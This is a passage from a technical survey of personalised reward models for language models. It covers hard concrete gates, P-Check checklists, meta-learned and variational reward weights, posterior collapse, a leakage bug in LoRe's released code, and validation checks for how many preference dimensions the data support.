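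Gumbel-softmax, also called the concrete distribution, relaxes the decision itself. To pick one of several options with given probabilities, a program can add a special kind of random noise to the logarithm of each probability and take the largest result. Gumbel-softmax replaces this last step with a softmax, which gives every option a share and the largest result the biggest share. With only two options, keep and drop, it reduces to

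$$g_j = \sigma\left(\frac{a_j + \ln\frac{v}{1-v}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature pushes $g_j$ close to 0 or 1, but it never gets there, so no dimension drops out completely.

The hard concrete gate, which Louizos and colleagues introduced, fixes this by stretching $g_j$ a little and clipping it:

$$m_j = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,g_j - 0.1)\big)$$

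Values of $g_j$ below 1/12 become exactly 0, and values above 11/12 become exactly 1. Between these limits, a small change in $a_j$ still changes the loss. With $\tau = 0.5$, the probability that the gate is not zero is $\sigma(a_j + 1.2)$. This is a smooth function of $a_j$, so it can serve as the penalty on the number of dimensions kept. The loss for $N$ target choices is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\Big[-\ln P_u(\text{choice } i \mid m) + \lambda \sum_j \Pr(m_j \neq 0)\Big]$$

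Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each dimension kept. Unlike an $\ell_1$ penalty, it is the same whether the dimension's weight is large or small.

After training, the designer removes the noise by setting $v$ to one half and $\tau$ to 1. A gate is then fully closed if $a_j$ is below about −2.4, fully open if it is above 2.4, and partly open in between.

Louizos and colleagues developed these gates to remove unneeded parts of neural networks. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies them to models of how materials respond to forces, using random noise only in the first training pass. If the gates are clipped, removing the noise early means that training on the data can't reopen a gate once it reaches exactly zero.

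### One pass through a gate

The user in the 100-user example who needs a screen-reader-friendly layout has a weight of 3 on layout and 1 on brevity. In one target pair, this user picks the answer that scores 0.5 higher on layout but 1 lower on brevity than the other. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the weights are known, the brevity gate is fully open, and the layout gate starts at $a = 0$.

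If the random draw is $v = 0.6$, then $g$ is 0.69 and the layout gate is 0.73. The reward difference is 0.73 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.10, so the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.52, and the loss is 0.65. The layout gate has a 77% chance of being nonzero, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds a penalty of 0.08.

Raising $a$ slightly from 0 lowers the choice loss at a rate of 0.365 per unit of $a$ and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.018. A gradient step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ from 0 to 0.35, which raises the chance that the gate isn't zero to 82%. A hard gate that started closed would have given the choice a probability of only 0.27, and it would have had no gradient to open it.

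The other 99 users have no weight on layout, so only the penalty affects their gates, which gradually close. If all 100 users shared one gate, the average pull towards opening it would be about 0.004, compared with 0.018 towards closing it, and the layout user would lose the dimension. To avoid this, the selector needs each user's history as input.

Over many choices, a gate tends to stay open if its dimension improves the average log probability by more than $\lambda$. Layout improves it by about 0.14 for the user who needs it, so its gate stays open. Accuracy can improve it by at most 0.02, so its gate closes for all 100 users. Closing the accuracy gate is harmless only if the gates control the profile and not the objective.

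### P-Check: a checklist for each request

*P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) has the selector write its output in words instead of using gates. A small language model reads the current request and a summary of the user's past choices, then writes a checklist of criteria for a good response. A second language model, the judge, uses the checklist to score responses. For a user who likes concise, factual answers and asks which of two phones to buy, the checklist might call for a comparison in short bullet points.

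The researchers first tested on 100 users whether judges needed such help. Given a user's history and request, four language models tried to pick the checklist that justified the user's preferred response over one that justified the rejected response. They were right only 50% to 53% of the time. When the researchers supplied the right checklist, the models picked the preferred response in new pairs 81% to 87% of the time. These higher figures are close to a best case, because GPT-4o wrote those checklists knowing the user's other choices for the same request.

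To create training data, GPT-4o-mini summarises each user's history. A language model then compares the preferred and rejected responses to another request and writes a checklist of criteria that only the preferred one meets. A judge scores both responses against the checklist, and the pipeline regenerates any checklist that doesn't give the preferred response the higher score.

Rejected responses are often bad, so these criteria could describe general quality instead of personal taste. The pipeline therefore adds responses written for people with different tastes. It sorts users into ten clusters by their summaries, then selects three users from the cluster farthest from the target user, choosing those whose preferences for the request seem most different from the target user's. Language models write a response for each of the three users. The three responses and the rejected response form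 a contrast set.

The judge then scores every response from 1 to 10 on every criterion. If $S^+$ is the preferred response's total score and $S^-$ is the average total in the contrast set, the importance of criterion $c$ is

$$\text{saliency}(c) = \frac{S^-_{\text{without } c}}{S^+_{\text{without } c}} - \frac{S^-}{S^+}$$

A criterion is important if removing it makes the contrast set look closer to the preferred response. The pipeline sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Here is an invented example for the question about phones:

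| Criterion | Preferred response | Contrast set, average | Saliency | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the phones feature by feature | 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 74% |
| Uses short bullet points | 8 | 4 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Gets the specifications right | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The last criterion gets no weight because the responses written for other people are equally accurate. The method is designed to filter out general quality, which here includes accuracy. It can also filter out personal preferences, because a criterion gets a positive score only if it separates the responses better than the whole checklist does. If the contrast set had averaged 6 on bullet points, the bullet-point criterion would also have scored zero, even though the preferred response would still have done better on it.

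Finally, the pipeline ranks the criteria by weight and labels them. Those that make up roughly the first 40% of the total weight become "Essential", those up to 90% become "Important", and the rest become "Optional". The checklist writer, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, learns to reproduce the labelled checklists from the summary and the request. This is ordinary language-model training on finished examples, so it needs no gradient through a keep-or-drop decision.

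For a new request, the judge scores a response on each checklist criterion and adds up the scores, weighted 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. Accuracy would therefore still count a little if it appeared on the checklist. P-Check drops a dimension by leaving it off the checklist, and it does not explicitly penalize long checklists.

### How well P-Check works

Seo and Lee trained P-Check on users from the PRISM dataset and tested it on other PRISM users and on two datasets from different sources. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, with judges of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

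| Method | PRISM: 8B | PRISM: 3B | Chatbot Arena: 8B | Chatbot Arena: 3B | BESPOKE: 8B | BESPOKE: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 52.8 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| Judge with free-form reasoning | 55.5 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 55.2 |
| Reward model with a description of the user | 62.7 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Judge with P-Check | 65.1 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 55.0 | 75.5 | 62.4 |

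P-Check's six scores average 63.4% (the paper gives 63.6%), about 10 percentage points more than the judge alone. The 19.61% improvement given in the paper is relative. The paper also reports that P-Check beat every other method at both judge sizes, but the reward model did slightly better on PRISM with the smaller judge. That reward model did little better than guessing on BESPOKE, where P-Check had its largest lead.

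On PRISM with the larger judge, P-Check scored almost 10 points higher than free-form reasoning, which learned from the same users, requests and choices. About half of that gain came from the saliency scores, since accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.0% without them. Removing them lowered accuracy even more on BESPOKE, from 75.5% to 66.7%. Removing the responses written for other users lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on PRISM, which is within the margin of error, and by 3.3 points on BESPOKE.

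The label weights may matter more than the paper suggests. The researchers tried 12 combinations and concluded that accuracy was not very sensitive to the weights, but test accuracy on PRISM ranged from 61.1% to 65.2%. That range is nearly as large as the effect of removing the saliency scores.

These tests also can't show whether P-Check neglects values that people share. The PRISM and Chatbot Arena test sets are deliberately weighted towards requests where general-purpose judges disagreed about the best response. Pairs in which one answer was plainly wrong would mostly have been filtered out, so a selector that ignored accuracy would score almost as well. Seo and Lee caution that P-Check is not a substitute for safety constraints. They also note that an invented criterion can distort the final score, and that tone or "feel" may be hard to put into a checklist.

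### Learning where to start

Another approach keeps every dimension and uses meta-learning to find starting weights that can be adapted quickly to new users. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta Reward Modeling, in which each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few learned reward functions. An inner loop starts from shared weights and adjusts them with one gradient step on a tenth of a user's training choices. An outer loop checks how well the adjusted weights predict the other nine tenths, then changes the starting weights and the reward functions so that later adjustments work better.

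Weights on dimensions with little evidence stay close to their starting values. When reward differences are small, a plain gradient step of size 1 moves each weight, on average, a fraction $s_j/4$ of the way from its starting value to the user's true weight, where $s_j$ is the variance of score differences on dimension $j$. In the 100-user example, this moves brevity the whole way, warmth a quarter of the way, layout 6% and accuracy 1%. If accuracy starts at the shared weight of 2, it stays there, as the users want. But layout also stays near its starting weight of 0.03, which is too low for the user who needs layout.

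The outer loop could fix this by rescaling the layout function so that it responds faster, but only if one user in 100 had enough influence on training. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight to users whose choices the adjusted model predicts badly. In their main experiments, each update involved only two users, so a user counted as hard to predict if their choices were harder to predict than the other user's.

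Meta Reward Modeling was only slightly more accurate than a single shared reward model. On PRISM, it predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for the shared model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 100 training pairs per user, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. The paper's headline results are slightly higher because they use embeddings from a newer reward model than most competing methods did. Fitting each user's weights without meta-learning lowered accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, below the shared model. Removing the extra emphasis on hard users lowered it to 64.5%.

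Some of the gain may come from a better shared reward rather than better personal weights. On PRISM, the inner loop takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which leaves the weights near their starting values unless the gradients are large. However, accuracy for new users rose with the number of examples they supplied, so the system adapts to some extent.

### Learning how uncertain a weight is

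Meta Reward Modeling gives each user one set of weights and no indication of how reliable they are. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents a user's preferences as a probability distribution. A neural network turns each of the user's choices into a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and VRF combines them:

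$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

More informative choices, which have lower variance, get more weight. If one choice gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives −1 with a variance of 4, the combined mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.8. The variance falls with every added choice, even if the choices contradict each other, so $\sigma_u$ mostly reflects how much evidence there is.

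VRF also learns a set of typical preferences, each with its own distribution and reward function. It gives more weight to the reward functions whose distributions are closer to the user's. A softmax produces the weights, so they are never exactly zero and VRF never drops a dimension outright.

When the reward functions disagree about a pair, VRF makes a less confident prediction. If $\mu_\Delta$ is the weighted average of their reward differences and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the weighted variance, the probability of the choice is

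$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose two equally weighted functions give differences of 3 and −1. The average is 1, which would normally give a probability of 0.73, but correcting for the variance of 4 reduces it to 0.65. This correction is sensible if it is uncertain which function describes the user. If the user is known to value both equally, the reward difference really is 1 and the correction moves the prediction too close to 0.5.

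On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a shared reward model. The difference was larger on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, where VRF predicted 95.1% of choices and the shared model 90.5% when preferences were most diverse. PReF, which starts from a table of users' choices, predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, which shows that weights fitted to a few choices can generalise badly. VRF's probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model.

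VRF's tests did not include Meta Reward Modeling, and the two papers' PRISM results are not comparable because they used different language models and data splits. Each method beat its own shared model on PRISM by less than 1.5 points. VRF does not need fitting to compute a new user's weights and took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit weights by gradient descent.

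### Shrinking a weight instead of dropping it

An estimate of uncertainty gives the designer an alternative to a keep-or-drop decision. Suppose a user's fitted weight is $\hat w$, the shared weight is $\bar w$, the between-user variance is $V$ and the error variance of the fitted weight is $E$. If weights vary normally between users, the best estimate is

$$\tilde w = \bar w + \frac{V}{V+E}\,(\hat w - \bar w)$$

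With little evidence, $E$ is large and the weight stays near the shared value. As evidence accumulates, the weight moves towards the user's own value. The table shows the fraction $V/(V+E)$ for the 100-user example, using the smallest possible error variance.

| Preference dimension | Shared weight | After 10 choices | After 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Brevity | 0 | 91% | 99% |
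| Warmth | 0 | 38% | 86% |
| Screen-reader-friendly layout | 0.03 | 5% | 36% |

Accuracy keeps its weight of 2 no matter how little information the data contain about it, whereas a gate would have dropped it. After ten choices, warmth gets a cautious personal weight instead of being either fully kept or dropped.

Layout does badly because a normal distribution poorly describes a need that one user has strongly and 99 don't have at all. Even if the fitted weight for this user were 3 after 100 choices, the formula would reduce it to 1.1. A distribution with two groups, 99% at zero and 1% at 3, works much better. After 100 choices, a fitted weight of 3 would make it almost certain that the user belongs to the small group. After ten choices, the same fitted weight would give a probability of only about 14%, because among so many users who don't need the layout, a few will get large fitted weights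 by chance.

VRF's results support using several groups. During training, VRF keeps each user's distribution close to a mixture of the typical preferences it has learned. Replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution lowered accuracy for new users from 95.1% to 91.4% on PersonalLLM and from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM.

### When the model ignores the user

Training can also fail by producing a model that gives every user the same reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this problem in Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method. There, one network (the encoder) compresses a user's choices into a list of numbers called the user variable, and another (the decoder) predicts rewards from the user variable and the text. The loss includes a penalty for moving the user variable away from a standard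 normal distribution:

$$-\ln P(\text{choices} \mid z) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{history}) \,\|\, \mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the user variable, $q$ is the encoder's distribution for it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from the standard normal. If the decoder can predict most choices from the text alone, training can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution. The user variable then carries no information and the decoder ignores it, which is called posterior collapse.

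Kim and Kim detected this collapse by creating an opposite for each user, swapping every preferred response with the rejected one. The mean of the user variable changed sign in a working model but stayed the same in a collapsed one.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, has three parts:

- An extra loss trains the encoder to give opposite users opposite means and the same variances.
- A series of transformations, called a flow, lets the user variable have a more complicated distribution than a single normal. It uses the information that reverses in the swap to shift the variable and the information that stays the same to scale it.
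- The decoder uses the user variable to rescale and shift the numbers that represent the text, which makes it harder to ignore.

The hardest test simulated four types of user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, following instructions or truthfulness. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. "Active units" is the share of the numbers in the user variable that differ noticeably between users.

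| Method | Choices predicted | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 57.4% | – |
| Variational Preference Learning | 57.1% | 0% |
| With the swap loss only | 57.2% | 0% |
| With the flow only | 59.1% | 11% |
| With the swap loss and the flow | 62.1% | 94% |
| With the flow and the new decoder | 62.1% | 93% |
| With all three parts | 62.2% | 96% |

The original method collapsed completely and did no better than a shared reward. The swap loss didn't help on its own and added only 0.1 points when combined with the other two parts. Most of the improvement came from the flow, though it also relies on swapped choices. The new decoder helped more when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices to simulate mistakes. On a smaller model, accuracy was 61.4% with the decoder and 58.1% without it.

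A user variable can have active units, and so differ between people, without containing anything useful about their preferences. In an easier test with two types of user, 91% of the original method's units were active on the larger model, but the method predicted choices no better than a shared reward (62.7% to 62.6%). A more direct check of a trained selector would be to give it another user's history and see whether held-out accuracy falls.

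Kim and Kim used only simulated users, so the size of the benefit for real people is unknown. There is some evidence that collapse is common when each user supplies few choices. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse in a system that leaves people's data on their own devices. The system uses Gumbel-softmax to decide how much each user's model borrows from other users, so that the model can learn from people with similar preferences.

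### What different training signals leave out

A selector learns to ignore whatever doesn't affect its training signal, so the choice of signal partly determines which values it will drop.

Most of these systems learn by predicting choices. A selector trained this way learns to ignore qualities on which the options rarely differ, such as accuracy in the 100-user example, and to ignore needs that are too rare to affect the average loss. P-Check's contrast set further trains the selector to ignore qualities that people with opposite tastes also want.

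The designer could also reward the selector when its chosen dimensions lead to a better final response. This would expose a reward that predicts recorded choices but produces bad behaviour, as happened with the simulated kitchen robot. But the selector would learn to ignore any dimension that the language model can't act on, and it would learn the errors of whatever judged the responses. Seo and Lee tested part of this idea. Using P-Check to pick the best of ten responses raised a quality score on BESPOKE from 51.6 to 59.8, and using it to train the model that wrote the responses raised the score to 61.2. In both cases, the checklist writer had already finished training, so it learned nothing from the quality of the responses.

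People could also label which dimensions are relevant to a request. Their labels could help the selector keep accuracy as a dimension even when every answer in the data is accurate, because labellers don't have to infer its importance from choices. But the labels would teach the selector to ignore things that people take for granted or don't realise affect them. They may also differ from models' judgments. In P-Check, people checked the checklists for the preliminary tests, but a language model supplied the scores behind the training labels.

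Researchers have tested generated checklists, distributions over weights, and learned starting weights on real people's choices. They have tested the swap-based remedy for collapse on simulated choices. All of these methods learned from choices or from labels derived from choices. None of these studies trained a selector on human relevance labels or on the quality of the final response, and none put hard concrete gates on preference dimensions. The gated selector in the worked example is therefore a proposal that combines existing parts.

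## Testing how many dimensions the data support

A selector returns a set of dimensions even when users' choices contain too little information to fit personal weights on them. Even if it keeps the right dimensions, errors in the weights can make the model's predictions worse than those of a model with no personal weights. To find out how many dimensions are worth keeping, a designer has to compare models on choices that were not used to fit any of them.

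### Splitting the data and choosing a number

The designer divides the choices into a training set for fitting weights, a validation set for choosing the number of dimensions, and a test set for the final comparison. All pairs from the same prompt or conversation turn need to go in the same set. In the original PRISM study, for example, participants rated responses from up to four language models to each opening message (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Four responses make six pairs. If some of those pairs are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by memorizing which response won. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this gives any trained model an unfair advantage over an untrained one.

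The designer then fits models with different numbers of dimensions and compares their accuracy on the validation set. Small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one model is better. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their method, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the settings they wanted to compare differed by about 0.1 points, so they had to start every model from the same values to avoid choosing a setting by luck. A cautious rule is to choose the smallest number of dimensions whose accuracy is within the noise of the best model's.

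This rule favours dimensions that matter to many users. In the 100-user example, suppose we know everyone's weights exactly and the score differences are normally distributed. A model with only brevity predicts about 76.5% of an ordinary user's choices. Adding warmth raises this to 77.6%, and adding accuracy raises it to 78.3%. Adding screen-reader-friendly layout raises the share of choices predicted from about 74% to 81% for the user who needs it, but by less than 0.1 points on average across all users. With 20 validation choices per user, we couldn't distinguish that average gain from chance. The designer should therefore look at the gains for individual users as well as the average, although 20 choices are also too few to confirm a gain of 7 points for one person.

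### Comparisons that isolate the personal part

A personal model may be more accurate than the reward model it started from only because training fit its shared weights to preferences common to everyone in the dataset. To check this, the designer can set every user's personal deviation to zero and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the improvement came from the shared weights.

Another check is to predict each user's choices with weights fitted to someone else. Suppose the personal weights score 66%, another user's weights score 62%, and the shared weights score 67%. The personal weights contain some information about their owners, because they beat another user's weights, but they are too noisy to be worth using, because they do worse than the shared weights. If another user's weights also scored 66%, there would be no sign that the personal weights captured anything specific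 to their owners.

The shared model also has to predict well. On PRISM, an ordinary logistic regression fitted to everyone's choices predicted 57.6% of held-out choices, less than the 59.0% predicted by the reward model it was meant to improve. The shared part of Eldagla and colleagues' model predicted 63.3%. A personal model that scored 61% would therefore seem useful if it were compared only with the logistic regression, even though it predicted fewer choices than the better shared model.

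### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, developed a widely used method for learning shared dimensions and choosing how many to keep. LoRe stands for low-rank reward modelling. Like PReF, it builds every user's reward from a few shared reward functions, called a basis, but its weights cannot be negative and must add up to one:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ub}\, a_b^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad w_{ub} \ge 0, \quad \sum_b w_{ub} = 1$$

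Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a frozen reward model's embedding of request $x$ and response $y$, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each $a_b$ is a direction in that embedding, and $w_{ub}$ is user $u$'s weight on it. For a new user, LoRe fits only the $B$ weights, as PReF does.

Bose and colleagues choose $B$, the number of basis directions, by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50. The choice matters because even a small basis can have more coefficients than there are comparisons to fit them. In their PRISM experiment, 643 training users supplied an average of 3.84 comparisons each, about 2,500 in total, while a basis of two directions has 8,192 coefficients.

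The table shows the accuracy they reported, averaged over training users and new users.

| Dataset | Original reward model | One reward trained for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse simulated users | 77.3% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 150 examples per training user | 56.8% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is unsurprising because each simulated user mostly follows one of ten existing reward models, so a small basis exists by construction. The PRISM result, which was more impressive because it showed an 8.5-point gain with real people and fewer than four comparisons per user, has not held up.

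### The formatting error

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list. The rejected responses therefore reached the reward model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas, so a model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets.

Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this error and about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, no better than the original reward model. Splitting the data by turn did not prevent the inflated accuracy because the test set had the same brackets. Every direction in the basis also converged on the one that detected the formatting, so anyone counting dimensions would have seen apparent support for only one, which had nothing to do with preferences.

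Another error in the released code affected the baseline. The code used a column from an unrelated matrix inside the network as the original reward direction, instead of loading the reward model's final layer.

LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, so the released code does not simply reproduce the paper. But Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, write that the preprocessing error is why the published results are higher than the corrected ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) also report, in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, that the released code did not reproduce LoRe's claimed advantage over a shared reward model.

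A test with random labels would have caught the formatting error. The designer randomly swaps the preferred and rejected responses in the raw data, then reruns the entire pipeline. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, since there is no longer anything to learn. Here it would have stayed near 98%, because the code would have put brackets around whichever response was randomly labeled rejected. The designer has to swap the labels before formatting the text, because swapping them afterwards would leave brackets on both preferred and rejected responses, and accuracy would fall to 50% despite the error.

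The 98% accuracy was also suspiciously high, because Dong and colleagues thought people's consistency in such judgments probably doesn't exceed 0.9. It should have prompted someone to print a few of the formatted pairs.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues use to separate shared weights $\bar w$ from personal deviations $\delta_u$, also learns its directions from frozen embeddings. It minimises

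$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,i}\ln\sigma\big(z_{ui}^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big) + \lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

The columns of $V$ are the shared directions, $z_{ui}$ is the embedding of the preferred response minus the embedding of the rejected one, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $N$ is the number of users. The two penalties let the designer shrink the personal deviations without also shrinking the shared reward.

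The researchers first applied Reward Basis Decomposition to 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. They held out a fifth of the conversation turns for validation and another fifth for testing, and tried between one and 20 directions. The original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across random starts. The gain was about the same for every number of directions, so the validation results would not justify keeping more than one.

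With five or more directions, LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the original reward model on the same data. It correctly predicted 99.5% of training choices but only 61% of test choices, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from how well they avoided fitting noise.

Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the personal part contributed nothing measurable. Removing the penalty that shrinks the deviations made no difference, so too strong a penalty does not seem to explain the result. A shortage of data does not seem to explain it either, because there was still no gain among the 37 users who each supplied at least 250 pairs.

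New users did no better. The researchers fitted the shared directions to 140 users, then fitted personal deviations for 60 others.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal deviations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

The loss with five pairs is about the same size as its variation between the three runs, so the true loss may be smaller. But none of the four amounts of data produced a gain. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points for these new users, nearly as much as for the users in the main experiment.

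### Could the method have missed personal preferences?

A result of zero can mean that there are no personal preferences to find or that the method cannot find them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore ran two positive controls, in which they planted preferences and checked whether the method recovered them.

In the first, they created 60 simulated users with different likes and dislikes, who all judged responses from the same pool. If each user had instead judged responses written specially for them, one shared direction that detected such responses could have predicted everyone's choices. In 37% of the pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. A single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, and a user's own direction predicted 91%. Using another user's direction instead lowered accuracy by an average of 40 points over four runs, compared with almost nothing on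 PRISM and Community Alignment.

In the second control, they planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They removed any existing preference along one direction, then split the users into two groups that wanted opposite things along it. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, using only 15 pairs per user. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal some kinds of preference.

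The planted preference was very strong, however. Its size was half the median length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along each one would be about 1/64 of its length, and the planted preference would be about 32 times that component. Real differences are not spread evenly, but many real preferences are probably much weaker than this one. A more informative control would weaken the planted preference until the method failed, to show how weak a preference it could detect.

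Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the embedding encodes in some other way. They used embeddings from only one reward model, and its training on pooled judgments may have removed information about personal taste. Even with simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own direction rather than someone else's.

### One signed dimension can replace two

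The number of dimensions needed also depends on whether weights can be negative. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so its basis needs both a brevity direction $v$ and its opposite, $-v$. A user with weight $w_1$ on $v$ and $w_2$ on $-v$ has the reward $(w_1-w_2)v$, which favors brevity if $w_1$ is larger and length if $w_2$ is larger.

LoRe requires each user's weights to add up to one, so with only one direction every user's single weight is one and LoRe cannot personalise at all. On simulated users, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices correctly with one direction and 88.8% with two, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0% with one.

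If directions can be mixtures, a model with non-negative weights needs $d+1$ of them to cover $d$ signed dimensions. For example, three directions pointing from the origin to the corners of a triangle around it can cover every combination of liking or disliking brevity and warmth. If each direction must have a simple name, such as "brevity" or "length", the model needs twice as many directions as signed dimensions. A claim that users have "five dimensions of preference" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights the model allows.

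### Positive results for personal models

Results on the Reddit summaries are more encouraging. Rezk and colleagues found that LoRe predicted 82.6% of new users' choices, compared with 73.7% for a shared reward model. These users supplied about 100 preferences each, far more than users in PRISM. But Rezk and colleagues probably used an easier version of the task. They describe the preferences in this dataset as binary and stylistic, and LoRe scored 16 points higher than in Bose and colleagues' own test. On PRISM, the best personalized method in the Rezk study scored 74.3%, below the shared model's 77.9%.

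Other methods, including Meta Reward Modeling and Variational Reward Factorization, have beaten shared models on PRISM, but by less than 1.5 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests that larger gains may be possible. The best general-purpose model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any domain, while the benchmark's "oracle", which indicates the best attainable result, was almost perfect. Personal information could therefore improve results considerably, but a system may not be able to infer that information from a handful of choices.

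The most direct evidence comes from the people who supplied the data. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, the second had instructions based on the participant's profile, and the third was fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences. The fourth was fine-tuned on the same preferences but had an additional input learned from the participant's own ratings, a personal mixture of shared components much like the weights in LoRe.

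Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personal version was only slightly better than the pooled one. Without the pooled version, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with an improvement that came mostly from training on a diverse group. The participants' tastes may also have changed in two years, which would have put the personal version at a disadvantage.

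### How varied the users must be

Personal weights are only useful if the shared directions are right, and learning those directions requires variety among the training users. Kang analyses this for a model that learns the directions and the weights together. Suppose there are $J$ shared features, user $i$ has the weight vector $\lambda_i$, and $g$ is the vector of errors in the learned features for some answer. Users' choices reveal these errors only through their effect on rewards, which has an average squared size of

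$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda_i^\top g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top\big]$$

If $G$ has full rank, every error changes at least one user's reward, so enough choices will expose it. Full rank requires $J$ users whose weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Suppose instead that all users have a weight of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth. A model that overstates an answer's brevity by 1 and understates its warmth by 2 still gives everyone the correct reward, so no amount of data from these users will reveal the mistake.

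Full rank is sufficient but not necessary for Kang's condition, which only concerns errors that could change the best answer. If the users meet this condition, even a simple system that keeps refitting its model and favours the answers it rates highest has bounded total regret. If they don't, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang shows that, for a system that learns from existing data, the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

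These theorems assume a fixed, finite set of users whose rewards are linear in the shared features and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to several options. They also assume that the candidate models form a closed and bounded set containing the true model, and that the features vary continuously with the text's embedding. The most demanding assumption is that each user's best answer beats every other answer by at least some fixed margin, because a chatbot can usually produce many almost equally good answers. Kang argues, however, that it is reasonable to treat imperceptible differences as ties.

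With these assumptions, the diversity condition may be unnecessary for existing users. Two models that give everyone the same rewards also recommend the same answers, and the fixed margin extends this to models that give nearly the same rewards. Kang's theorem for existing data relies on the regularity assumptions alone. Diversity matters much more for new users. In the example above, the error about brevity and warmth does no harm until someone who cares only about brevity uses the system.

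Meeting the condition also reveals little about how much data a system needs. In the 100-user example, one person's need for a screen-reader-friendly layout is enough to give $G$ full rank, but learning a layout feature from that person's choices could take a very long time. Kang's main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users and ten features. Regret levelled off early, as expected from the theorem, but the users were deliberately diverse, so the simulation didn't test what happens without that diversity.

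### Better predictions may not produce better answers

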